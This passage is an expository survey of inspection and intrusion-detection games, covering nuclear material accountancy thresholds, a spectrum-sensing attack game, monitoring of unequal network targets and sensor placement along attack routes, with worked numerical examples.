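The inspector's best test divides the probability of a reading under a violation by its probability under legal behaviour, and raises an alarm when this likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same data detects more violations at the same or a lower false-alarm probability.

Kallas points out that this approach needs neither the prior probability of a signal nor a penalty for each kind of error, both of which are hard to know. The prior probability is even harder to know in a game, because the opponent chooses it. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) applies the same idea to a defender who doesn't know how likely an outside party is to be an attacker, and who may use any test whose false-alarm probability stays under a set limit.

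The lemma lets Avenhaus and Zamir split their game in two. In the first game, the false-alarm probability is fixed and the operator has already decided to divert. This game is zero-sum: the inspector picks a test and the operator picks a way of diverting. Its solution gives the highest detection probability the inspector can guarantee for each false-alarm probability. The second game determines the false-alarm probability and how often the operator diverts.

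The first game matters when the operator can spread a diversion over several accounting periods. If the errors are normal, the inspector's best test adds up the material unaccounted for over all the periods. The operator gains nothing against this test by dividing the diversion differently, since only the total counts. The inspector also can't do better if the operator uses one particular division, because the total is then the right statistic to use by the lemma. For two periods with equally accurate measurements, that division is half and half.

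This solution assumes the inspector doesn't mind waiting until the last period. If early detection is valuable and the operator can abandon a half-finished diversion, the equations become too complex to solve by hand, so Avenhaus and Zamir solve them numerically.

### The equilibrium false-alarm probability

Suppose the inspector keeps its threshold secret. Legal behaviour gives the operator $-hP_f$ on average, and diverting gives it $(1-P_d)-bP_d$. It is indifferent when

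$$P_d=\frac{1+hP_f}{1+b}.$$

Avenhaus and Zamir show that exactly one threshold satisfies this equation. The possible pairs of $P_f$ and $P_d$ form a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and bends downwards, and the equation describes a straight line that crosses it once.

The operator's probability of diverting, $q$, has to make that threshold the inspector's best choice:

$$q=\frac{e}{e+(1-d)\,P_d'(P_f)}.$$

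The slope $P_d'(P_f)$ is the likelihood ratio of a reading at the threshold. By the formula, the inspector must be indifferent about raising an alarm after such a reading.

With the invented values $b=1$, $h=0.2$, $e=0.1$, $d=0.5$ and $\mu/\sigma=2$, the false-alarm probability is 2.3% and the detection probability is 50%. The slope is 7.3, so the operator diverts 2.7% of the time. When a reading is right at the threshold, the probability of a diversion is one in six. At that probability, the expected harm from a false alarm equals the expected harm from missing a diversion.

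A heavier penalty reduces violations in this game. If $b$ rises from 1 to 3, diversions fall from 2.7% to 0.7%. A detection probability of 25% is then enough to keep the operator indifferent, so the inspector can raise its threshold and act only on stronger evidence. A reading at the new threshold is 28 times as likely under a diversion as under legal behaviour, so the operator must divert less often to keep the inspector indifferent about acting on it. In the radio game the manager had no threshold to move, so a heavier penalty reduced checking but not violations.

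### Announcing the test

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that only the inspector in such a game can usefully announce its strategy in advance, because the other party has promised to comply and can hardly announce that it will sometimes violate that promise.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies this to thresholds. In the simplest case, the announced threshold satisfies the same indifference equation as the secret one. The indifferent operator behaves legally when the threshold is announced but sometimes diverts when it is secret. In the example, announcing the threshold reduces the inspector's average loss from 0.022 to 0.0023, and the remaining loss comes entirely from false alarms.

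As with announced surveillance, the inspector has to resist saving effort once the operator is deterred. Here the temptation is to raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) report in *Inspection Games over Time* that announcing the strategy changes almost nothing when inspections can miss violations but never raise false alarms.

Inspectors in practice usually choose a conventional false-alarm probability, such as 1% or 5%. In the example, an operator who knows that the probability is 5% loses on average by diverting, while one who knows that it is 1% always diverts. The inspector's average loss is 0.005 at 5% and 0.81 at 1%.

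Avenhaus and Krieger say that nobody has yet used their method for choosing the false-alarm probability in practice, because it depends on knowing both sides' payoffs. The method can also fail to deter violations. In their game the operator gains from a violation for as long as it goes undiscovered, so even an inspection that misses nothing may come too late to make the violation unprofitable. Depending on the payoffs, the inspector may be able to deter the operator with any false-alarm probability above some minimum, only with one inside a certain range, or not at all. That range has an upper limit because false alarms also penalise an operator who behaves legally.

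What counts as a good test can also depend on timing. Avenhaus and Okada show that when the timing of an alarm doesn't affect the payoffs, the inspector can judge a test by its overall false-alarm and detection probabilities. If inspections continue indefinitely and the payoffs shrink over time in a particular way, the inspector can instead use the average time to an alarm under legal and under illegal behaviour.

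Arms-control officials often object that game theorists assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, replies that showing legal behaviour is an equilibrium requires working out the consequences of a violation. The objection would be stronger against the secret version, which predicts some cheating, than against the announced version.

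### The threshold of the radio sensor

The radio sensor in the one-channel game is an energy detector, which averages the squares of its samples and reports a signal when the average is high enough. Measure this average in units of the noise power, and let $n$ be the number of real-valued samples. With noise alone, the average has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$. A noise-like signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of $\gamma$ multiplies both by $1+\gamma$. Setting the threshold $z$ standard deviations above the mean for noise gives

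$$P_d=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{n/2}-z}{1+\gamma}\right).$$

This formula differs from the one for material accountancy because the signal also increases the spread of the readings. With 1,500 samples and a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB ($\gamma=0.1$), it becomes $P_d=\Phi\big((2.739-z)/1.1\big)$. A false-alarm probability of 10% ($z=1.282$) then gives a detection probability of 91%, and a false-alarm probability of 1% ($z=2.326$) gives 65%.

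The following table shows the results of the earlier equilibrium formulas for these pairs, with the other numbers unchanged from the worked example. Both players know the threshold, and the imitation reaches the sensor as faintly as the licensed signal does.

| False-alarm probability | Licensed transmissions missed | Probability of attack | Surveillance after a disallowed reading | Successful attacks per 1,000 frames |
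|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1% | 7.2% | 24.9% | 43 |
| 10% | 9% | 4.0% | 24.1% | 22 |
| 1% | 35% | 2.9% | 20.4% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 7 |
| 0.02% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering the false-alarm probability from 10% to 1% reduces attacks from 4.0% to 2.9% of frames. The share of frames in which an attack clears a free channel falls from 2.9% to 1.5%. Surveillance then catches some of these attackers, leaving the 22 and 12 successful attacks shown in the table.

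Attacks become rarer because each disallowed reading is better evidence of an attack. If the attacker kept attacking in 4.0% of frames, the share of disallowed readings that come with an attack would rise from 12.5% to about 16%. The manager breaks even at 12.5%, so it would check every disallowed reading. The attacker therefore has to attack less often, until the share falls back to 12.5%.

The quantity that matters is how often a disallowed reading occurs without an attack compared with how often it occurs during one:

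$$\frac{p_N}{p_A}=\pi+(1-\pi)\frac{P_f}{P_d}.$$

Avenhaus finds a similar dependence for an inspector who has a fixed test and decides only whether to use it, with violations becoming rarer as the ratio of false alarms to detections falls. On the radio channel, the licensed user limits the improvement because its signals trigger the sensor even if noise never does. With $\pi=0.2$, the ratio falls from 0.29 to 0.21 and can't go below 0.2, so the probability of attack stays above about 2.8% as long as attacking is worthwhile.

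Successful attacks fall faster than total attacks because the less sensitive sensor also misses more of the imitations. An attacker could respond by transmitting more strongly. But even if every imitation set off the sensor, successful attacks would fall from 22 to about 12 per 1,000 frames, because the attacker would have to attack less often.

### Interference that the payoff table leaves out

The last row of the table has no attacks because the sensor misses so many signals that imitating the licensed user is no longer worthwhile. But the sensor also misses 77% of the licensed user's real transmissions, so the network usually fails to make way for them.

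Nothing in the 2016 payoff table counts against this, because the manager's expected payoff is zero in every row and it has no reason to prefer one threshold to another. Letting the manager choose its threshold in secret makes the problem worse. If attacks occurred in more than 2.8% of frames, the manager could gain by raising the threshold far enough and checking every disallowed reading, which would deter the attacker. At lower attack rates, the manager wouldn't check at all, and attacking would benefit the attacker unless the sensor missed most attacks. So when the imitation is faint, the sensor detects at most a quarter of the licensed user's transmissions in every equilibrium.

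When the sensor misses the licensed user, other radios interfere with that user's transmissions. Preventing this interference is the sensor's main purpose, but the table includes no penalty for it. The table also omits the free frames that the network wastes after false alarms.

| Per 1,000 frames | False-alarm probability 10% | False-alarm probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 22 | 12 |
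| Free frames lost to false alarms | 77 | 8 |
| Frames with interference to the licensed user | 19 | 71 |

The higher threshold prevents about 10 successful attacks but causes 52 more frames with interference. Counting only these two effects, it is worthwhile only if a frame of interference does less than a fifth of the harm of a successful attack. If losing a free frame to a false alarm is as bad as losing one to an attacker, the higher threshold is better as long as a frame of interference is less than about 1.5 times as bad as either loss. Most of the benefit in that case comes from having fewer false alarms.

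The CBRS rules leave little choice for naval radar because they require a detection probability of at least 99%. The sensor in this example could reach 99% only with a false-alarm probability of 43%, which would nearly double the number of successful attacks.

A longer measurement eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, but it leaves less time for data in every frame. With about 4,800 samples instead of 1,500, the same detector achieves a 1% false-alarm probability and 99% detection. The probability of attack is then 2.9%, with about 17 successful attacks per 1,000 frames.

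The calculation also assumes that the noise power is known exactly. If the noise is 5% stronger than the value used to set the threshold, a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 18% with 1,500 samples and more than 50% with 4,800. Taking more samples therefore helps only if the sensor can also measure the noise more accurately.

A manager that can commit to a surveillance rate has less reason to make its sensor insensitive. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm probability is 1% reduces the checks needed to deter all attacks from the earlier 63 per 1,000 frames to about 28, but it prevents no additional attacks. Apart from the checks, the manager faces the same tradeoff between wasted frames and interference as a network with no attacker.

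## Sensors that miss attacks and raise false alarms in computer and infrastructure networks

The radio manager and the nuclear inspector act after seeing a reading. A company that monitors its own computers often has to choose which machines to watch before its sensors report anything, so a false alarm can't mislead it about where to look. The false alarm still uses up resources, such as the time of the staff who investigate it. The attackers in this section are blind in that they can't see where the manager is looking, but they know what each target is worth and how reliable the sensors are.

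### Spreading the monitoring over unequal targets

*A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (Chen and Leneutre, 2009) studies a network in which some machines are worth more than others. Target $i$ has value $W_i$. If an attack on it goes undetected, the attacker gains $W_i$ and the manager loses the same amount. If the manager detects the attack, the attacker loses $W_i$ and the manager gains it.

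Monitoring a target detects an attack there with probability $P_d$. If there is no attack, it raises a false alarm with probability $P_f$. All costs are fractions of the target's value: $c_A$ for an attack, $c_S$ for monitoring and $c_F$ for a false alarm. The payoffs for one target are as follows, with the manager's first.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0;\ 0$ | $-W_i;\ (1-c_A)W_i$ |
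| Monitoring | $-(P_fc_F+c_S)W_i;\ 0$ | $(2P_d-1-c_S)W_i;\ (1-2P_d-c_A)W_i$ |

The factor of 2 appears because detection turns a gain of $W_i$ into a loss of $W_i$.

Let $a_i$ be the probability that the attacker attacks target $i$ and $s_i$ the probability that the manager monitors it. An attack on target $i$ is worth

$$W_i\,(1-c_A-2P_ds_i)$$

to the attacker on average. Monitoring the target changes the manager's expected payoff by

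$$W_i\,\big[(2P_d+P_fc_F)\,a_i-(P_fc_F+c_S)\big].$$

With one attacker and one monitor, the attack probabilities add up to at most 1, and so do the monitoring probabilities.

### Which targets are worth attacking

Suppose three targets have values of 10, 6 and 2. The detector catches 60% of attacks and has a false-alarm probability of 10%. An attack costs 10% of the target's value, monitoring costs 5% and a false alarm costs 50%. (All these numbers are invented.)

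The manager wants to leave the attacker no especially attractive target, so it spreads its monitoring until every target that it watches offers the attacker the same payoff, $v$. If it watches the $n$ most valuable targets and uses all its monitoring time, then

$$v=\frac{n(1-c_A)-2P_d}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/W_j},\qquad s_i=\frac{1-c_A-v/W_i}{2P_d}.$$

We find $n$ by starting with the most valuable target and adding the next one as long as an attack on it would be worth more than $v$ if nobody watched it. Watching target 1 alone would make $v$ negative, so target 2 must be included. With two targets, $v$ is $0.6/0.267=2.25$. An attack on target 3 is worth only 1.8 even though nobody watches it, so the attacker does not attack it.

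Chen and Leneutre use the term "sensible target set" for the targets worth attacking, and advise the manager to ignore the rest. In their two simulated networks of ten targets, the set contained six targets in the network with low costs and a good detector, and four in the network where costs mattered more and the detector was worse.

The attack probabilities are the two numbers that add up to 1 and make monitoring equally worthwhile to the manager at both targets.

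| Target | Value | Probability of attack | Probability of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 39.5% | 56.25% |
| 2 | 6 | 60.5% | 43.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The attacker's expected payoff is 2.25 per period and the manager's is −3.64. The attacker hits target 2, the less valuable one, more often than target 1, much as the radio attacker prefers the busier channel. Catching an attack on target 2 is worth less to the manager, so attacks there must be more frequent or the manager would move all its monitoring to target 1.

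Sensor errors don't cause this pattern. *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2019) solves a similar game with no costs and sensors that never err. Under its formulas, with the same three values and one sensor, the manager again never watches target 3 and the attacker never attacks it. The attacker chooses target 1 with probability 37.5% and target 2 with probability 62.5%, while the manager watches target 1 with probability 62.5% and target 2 with probability 37.5%.

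The outcome depends on how monitoring works. In Chen and Leneutre's game, doubling the monitoring of a target doubles the chance of detecting an attack there. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (Xu and Lui, 2022) lets both players divide resources such as staff and machines, with each extra unit adding less than the one before. The manager still gives more to the more valuable of any two targets it defends. The attacker may do the same or avoid the valuable, well-defended targets, depending on how effective the defence is.

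A manager should also be careful about ignoring low-value targets. Target 3 is safe only because the manager is short of monitoring time and the other targets are still worth attacking. With just over 10% more monitoring time, $v$ falls below 1.8, and the attacker starts to attack target 3 as well.

### When the manager has enough monitors

With several monitors, the manager can watch each target often enough to make attacks there worth nothing on average. The two indifference conditions then apply to each target separately:

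$$s_i=\frac{1-c_A}{2P_d},\qquad a_i=\frac{P_fc_F+c_S}{2P_d+P_fc_F}.$$

In the example, the manager monitors each target 75% of the time and the attacker attacks each one 8% of the time. The monitoring adds up to 2.25 targets per period, so the manager needs three monitors. The manager's loss falls from 3.64 to 1.44 per period. Announcing rates slightly above 75% would stop the attacks and leave a loss of about 1.35. About two thirds of the alarms are false. If the detector caught less than 45% of attacks, an attack would be profitable even under constant monitoring, so monitoring would not deter the attacker.

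The attack rate of 8% is also the point at which monitoring starts to be worthwhile. If the attacker could attack in only 5% of periods, the manager would do best not to monitor at all. In an earlier game by Liu and colleagues (2006), the manager faces another network user who may be malicious, and likewise never monitors if the probability of malice is low enough. *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, 2013) prints a formula for this threshold that can't be right, since it never gives less than 100%. The survey's payoffs, which set the loss from a false alarm equal to the full value of the target, imply a threshold of $(P_f+c_S)/(2P_d+P_f)$, or 11.5% with the example's other numbers.

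The attack rate is the same for every target only because all the costs are proportional to value. That proportionality is doubtful for false alarms, since an analyst may need an hour to dismiss one whether it comes from a payroll server or a printer. Suppose monitoring any of the three targets costs 0.3 and any false alarm costs 3, as they already do for target 2. The attack rates then become 4.9%, 8% and 22%. The least valuable target attracts the most attacks because the manager gains little from monitoring it relative to the cost.

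Chen and Leneutre also consider having several monitors watch the same target and raising an alarm only if enough of them agree. If three monitors make independent errors and two must agree, the detection probability rises from 60% to 65% and the false-alarm probability falls from 10% to 2.8%. But monitoring a target costs three times as much, so in the example the attack rate rises from 8% to 12.5% and the manager is worse off. If monitoring cost 1% of a target's value instead of 5%, requiring agreement would lower the attack rate from 4.8% to 3.4%, though the manager would need seven monitors instead of three.

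In Chen and Leneutre's game, both error rates are the same for every target, and the manager can't change them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) drops that restriction by letting the defender use any classifier, and shows that in equilibrium the defender uses only thresholds on the attacker's reward. Chen and Leneutre also assume that the values of different targets are unrelated, which excludes an intruder who breaks into a low-value machine to reach a high-value one.

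### Placing sensors along routes

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker that must travel through a network to reach its targets. The network is a set of places joined by links, such as the corridors of a building. The attacker can stay out, or it can enter at one of several known points and send attacks to several targets at once, with one route to each.

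The manager can put one sensor on each link. For each sensor it chooses a type, and whether the data are processed on the spot or on a shared server. A complete choice, $z$, is a configuration, and it has to satisfy three limits. The sensors must not cost more than the budget, the server must be able to handle the data sent to it, and the probability of at least one false alarm must stay under a cap:

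$$1-\prod_e\big(1-f_e(z)\big)\ \le\ \bar P_f,$$

where $f_e(z)$ is the false-alarm probability of the sensor on link $e$, or zero if there is none.

Sensors can also miss an intruder. If $p_e(z)$ is the probability of detection on link $e$ and the sensors err independently, the attacker gets through route $r$ undetected with probability

$$q_r(z)=\prod_{e\in r}\big(1-p_e(z)\big).$$

The payoff from a route to target $t$ is an average of two numbers. For the attacker it is

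$$q_r(z)\,U_A^u(t)+\big(1-q_r(z)\big)\,U_A^d(t),$$

where $U_A^u(t)$ is a positive payoff for an undetected attack and $U_A^d(t)$ a negative one for a detected attack. The manager's payoff has the same form with the signs reversed, and both players add up their payoffs over all the routes used. The false alarms appear only in the cap.

In the paper's experiments, the weakest type of sensor detects an intruder about 30% of the time and has a false-alarm probability of 0.15%. The strongest detects an intruder 76% of the time and has a false-alarm probability of 0.55%. Four weak sensors on different links of a route miss an intruder 24% of the time, the same as one strong sensor, and produce nearly the same number of false alarms, but they cost more than twice as much. The cap on false alarms therefore hardly favours either type here, while the budget clearly favours the strong one. A cap of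 5% would allow nine strong sensors in the whole network.

### Two routes and one sensor

Lin and colleagues use a small network to show that fixed choices may not be stable. Two separate routes each lead to a different target, and the manager has one sensor that never misses. An undetected attack gives the attacker a payoff of 3 and the manager −1, while a detected attack gives the attacker −1 and the manager 1.

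| Manager's payoff; attacker's payoff | Route 1 only | Route 2 only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | −1; 3 | −1; 3 | −2; 6 |
| Sensor on route 1 | 1; −1 | −1; 3 | 0; 2 |
| Sensor on route 2 | −1; 3 | 1; −1 | 0; 2 |

If the sensor is on route 1, the attacker does best to use only route 2. The manager would then move the sensor to route 2, and the attacker would switch to route 1. If there is no sensor, the attacker uses both routes, and the manager gains by adding a sensor. So the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

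If the manager guards route 1 with probability $x$ and route 2 otherwise, route 1 is worth $3-4x$ to the attacker and route 2 is worth $4x-1$. Both values are at least zero when $x$ is between 1/4 and 3/4, so attacking both routes is a best response. The sensor then catches exactly one of the two attacks whichever route it is on, so the manager is indifferent between the routes. Every $x$ from 1/4 to 3/4 therefore gives an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 for the manager and 2 for the attacker. Lin and colleagues mention only the even split. Outside this range, the attacker would drop the route that the manager guards more often, and the manager would move the sensor to the other route.

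Hiding the sensor raises the manager's payoff by 1, because an attacker who could see it would use the unguarded route and leave the manager with −1. Randomising which route is guarded doesn't deter the attacker, however, because making both routes unprofitable would require guarding each more than 75% of the time, which takes two sensors.

The game is simpler when the sensor detects fewer than 75% of attacks. Even the guarded route is then profitable, so the attacker uses both routes whether or not it can see the sensor. Either placement is therefore part of a pure-strategy equilibrium, and the manager gains nothing by hiding the sensor. With a detection probability of 58%, for example, the manager's payoff is −0.84 in every case.

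### Why a hidden draw defeats the shortest-path calculation

If the attacker can see the configuration, its best route to a target is the one with the largest product of the probabilities $1-p_e$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if each link has a length of $-\log(1-p_e)$, the safest route is the shortest one. Standard route-finding software can find it almost instantly. For instance, two links with 30% detection each have a total length of 0.71, so they are safer than a single link with 58% detection, whose length is 0.87.

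This method fails when the attacker knows the probabilities of the different configurations but not which one the manager has drawn. Lin and colleagues give an example with two stages, at each of which the attacker goes left or right. The manager tosses one coin and, using perfect sensors, guards the right branch at both stages if it lands heads and the left branch at both if it lands tails. An attacker who takes the same branch twice gets through half the time, while one who switches branches is always caught.

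No set of lengths for the four branches can reproduce this. The left-left and right-right routes can succeed, so all four branches must have finite lengths. The two mixed routes would then also have finite lengths and some chance of success, but they always fail. Branch lengths cannot capture this because the two stages are not independent. An attacker who has gone left and met no sensor can infer that the left branch is open at the next stage too.

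In this example the manager hurts itself by using a single coin. If it tossed a separate coin at each stage, every route would succeed a quarter of the time and the shortest-path method would work again. But a limited budget often rules out separate coins, because a sensor placed on one link is unavailable for the others.

Finding the best route against a hidden draw is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Lin and colleagues prove this by chaining many two-branch stages together, so that each route corresponds to a way of dividing a set of points into two groups. Finding the best route then solves MAX-CUT, which is known to be NP-hard. The result holds even with only one target.

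The manager's problems are hard as well. Finding the best fixed configuration against an attacker who sees it is NP-hard, even if all sensors are perfect and the only limit is on their number. The same is true of finding the best configuration against known probabilities of attack on each route, and of finding the best probabilities to announce. These are worst-case results, and the problems may be much easier on particular networks.

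### How close the approximate methods come

Lin and colleagues therefore offer two approximate methods. The first, RADAR, looks for a good fixed configuration against an attacker who can see it. It starts with the best available sensor on every link, which usually exceeds the limits. It then downgrades or removes sensors one step at a time, choosing steps that reduce the excess most for the least loss of payoff. Once the configuration is within the limits, it tries upgrading sensors and exchanging them between links until no change helps.

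The second method, RGR, handles randomised strategies. It starts with a small game that has only a few configurations and attacks. It solves that game, searches for better options for each player, adds them to the game and repeats. It uses RADAR to search for configurations.

The following table gives the errors in the manager's payoff, as a percentage of the range of the manager's possible payoffs in the game.

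| Method | Compared with | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, attacker sees the sensors | Best fixed configuration, 3,500 cases | 3.64% | 48.4% |
| RGR, simultaneous play | One Nash equilibrium of the full game, 500 cases | 0.466% | 15.7% |
| RGR, attacker knows the probabilities | One Stackelberg equilibrium of the full game, 500 cases | 0.433% | 4.34% |

RADAR found the best configuration in 47% of cases. A simpler rule that starts with no sensors and keeps adding the most useful one had a mean error of 43%, probably because a single sensor often only diverts the attacker to another route, so adding the first sensor brings no benefit and the rule stops.

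The two differences reported for RGR do not necessarily mean that it performed worse, because RGR may find a different Nash equilibrium from the reference calculation, with a different payoff. The Stackelberg comparison is also flawed because RGR may overlook one of the attacker's better routes and so overestimate the manager's payoff.

The experiments also show how much hiding the manager's draw affects the attacker's search for a best response. One shortcut is to find the best response to each configuration the manager might have drawn and then compare the resulting routes. These routes were enough to form a best response in only 54% of comparisons. A broader search that also proposed routes fairly safe against all the configurations succeeded in 99%.

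All these comparisons come from networks with at most eight places, because larger games were too big to solve exactly. The Nash version of RGR finished only 87 of 100 runs on irregular, randomly generated networks with ten places, although it finished every run on more regular networks of the same size. The Unguard network that Kouam and Rass studied has 33 nodes, so good results on the small networks are weak evidence about one of that size. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their records omit the basic budget, server limit and false-alarm cap. With false-alarm probabilities as low as 0.55% per sensor, it is quite possible that the cap seldom had any effect.

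### Sensors that choose their direction separately

A different choice of payoff makes large games much easier to solve. In *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026) study cameras that can each point in one of several directions. The manager chooses where to install the cameras, then randomises their directions. An intruder picks a path without seeing the directions. Ten cameras with four directions each have 1,048,576 joint settings, too many for the usual linear programme.

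The manager's payoff is minus the logarithm of the probability that all the cameras miss the intruder. The intruder's payoff is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. Because of the logarithm, the cameras' contributions add up, so the manager can choose the best direction for each camera separately, comparing 40 numbers instead of a million.

The solution method works in rounds. The intruder starts with equal weights on all paths. In each round, each camera turns to the direction that works best against the current weights, and the intruder then shifts weight towards the paths the cameras covered least. Over many rounds, the average behaviour of both sides approaches a Nash equilibrium. In tests with five cameras and 50 paths, the payoffs settled within a few hundred rounds.

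But the logarithm changes the manager's goal. Suppose one strategy always misses the intruder on half of all days and misses it 1% of the time on the rest, while another misses it 30% of the time every day. The intruder gets through 50.5% of the time against the first strategy and 30% against the second. But the average of the logarithms favours the first strategy, because it gives so much weight to the days with a 1% miss rate. Bhargav and colleagues describe the value of their game as the best guaranteed probability of a missed detection, which isn't correct when the manager randomises. Lin and colleagues also average logarithms to suggest routes for the attacker, but then recalculate each route's true probability of success.

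Bhargav and colleagues place the cameras one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the value of the game most. They prove that the resulting value is at least half of the best possible value minus an error term. Under their general limit on that term, the guarantee is negative for two or more cameras and therefore uninformative. They say the term is usually much smaller in practice. The main evidence for the method is their simulations, in which it came close to the best placement.

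Their model has no false alarms. Adding a camera can never lower the manager's payoff, so the only reason to stop is the budget.

### Charging for false alarms and capping them

Chen and Leneutre penalize the manager for each false alarm, while Lin and colleagues limit the total. The choice affects what happens when the sensors get worse.

In the three-target example with one monitor, suppose the false-alarm probability doubles from 10% to 20%. If each false alarm adds to the manager's loss, the monitoring probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the attacker's payoffs. The attacks shift slightly, and the manager's loss grows from 3.64 to 3.87 per period. If false alarms instead add nothing to the loss but may occur in at most 10% of periods without an attack, on average, the manager must monitor half as often.

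| False-alarm probability and rule | Attacks on targets 1 and 2 | Monitoring of targets 1 and 2 | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, charged | 39.5%, 60.5% | 56.25%, 43.75% | 2.25 |
| 20%, charged | 40.4%, 59.6% | 56.25%, 43.75% | 2.25 |
| 20%, capped at 10% on average | 38.5%, 61.5% | 37.5%, 12.5% | 4.50 |

Under the charge, only the manager suffers from the worse detector. Under the cap, the attacker's payoff doubles.

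Lin and colleagues' cap is even stricter because it applies to every configuration, not just to the average. Under a 10% cap of this kind, a manager couldn't use this detector at all, even on alternate days. The attacker would then attack target 1 every time and gain 9.

With enough monitors, a charge for false alarms does affect the attacker. Each target then has its own break-even attack rate, and doubling the false-alarm probability raises that rate from 8% to 11.5% because the manager needs more attacks to justify the extra false alarms. A cap on false alarms instead applies to all targets together, so a noisy sensor at one entrance uses up part of the allowance for the others. The attacker can then benefit at an entrance where the sensors are no worse.

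A charge makes sense if each false alarm takes roughly the same amount of staff time and the manager knows what that time is worth. A cap doesn't require that estimate, and it suits a team that can handle a certain number of alarms but starts to ignore them beyond that. However, a cap gives the manager no reason to reduce false alarms below the limit. If the cap is 5%, a configuration with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm is treated the same as one with a 4.9% chance. A manager could use both, with a charge for ordinary false alarms and a cap at the point where the staff can no longer keep up.

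Both models assume that a detected attack brings the same result however many false alarms came before it, so they leave out the harm false alarms do when staff stop believing them. If tired staff overlook real alarms, the effective detection probability falls as false alarms accumulate, and an attacker might then set off false alarms on purpose.
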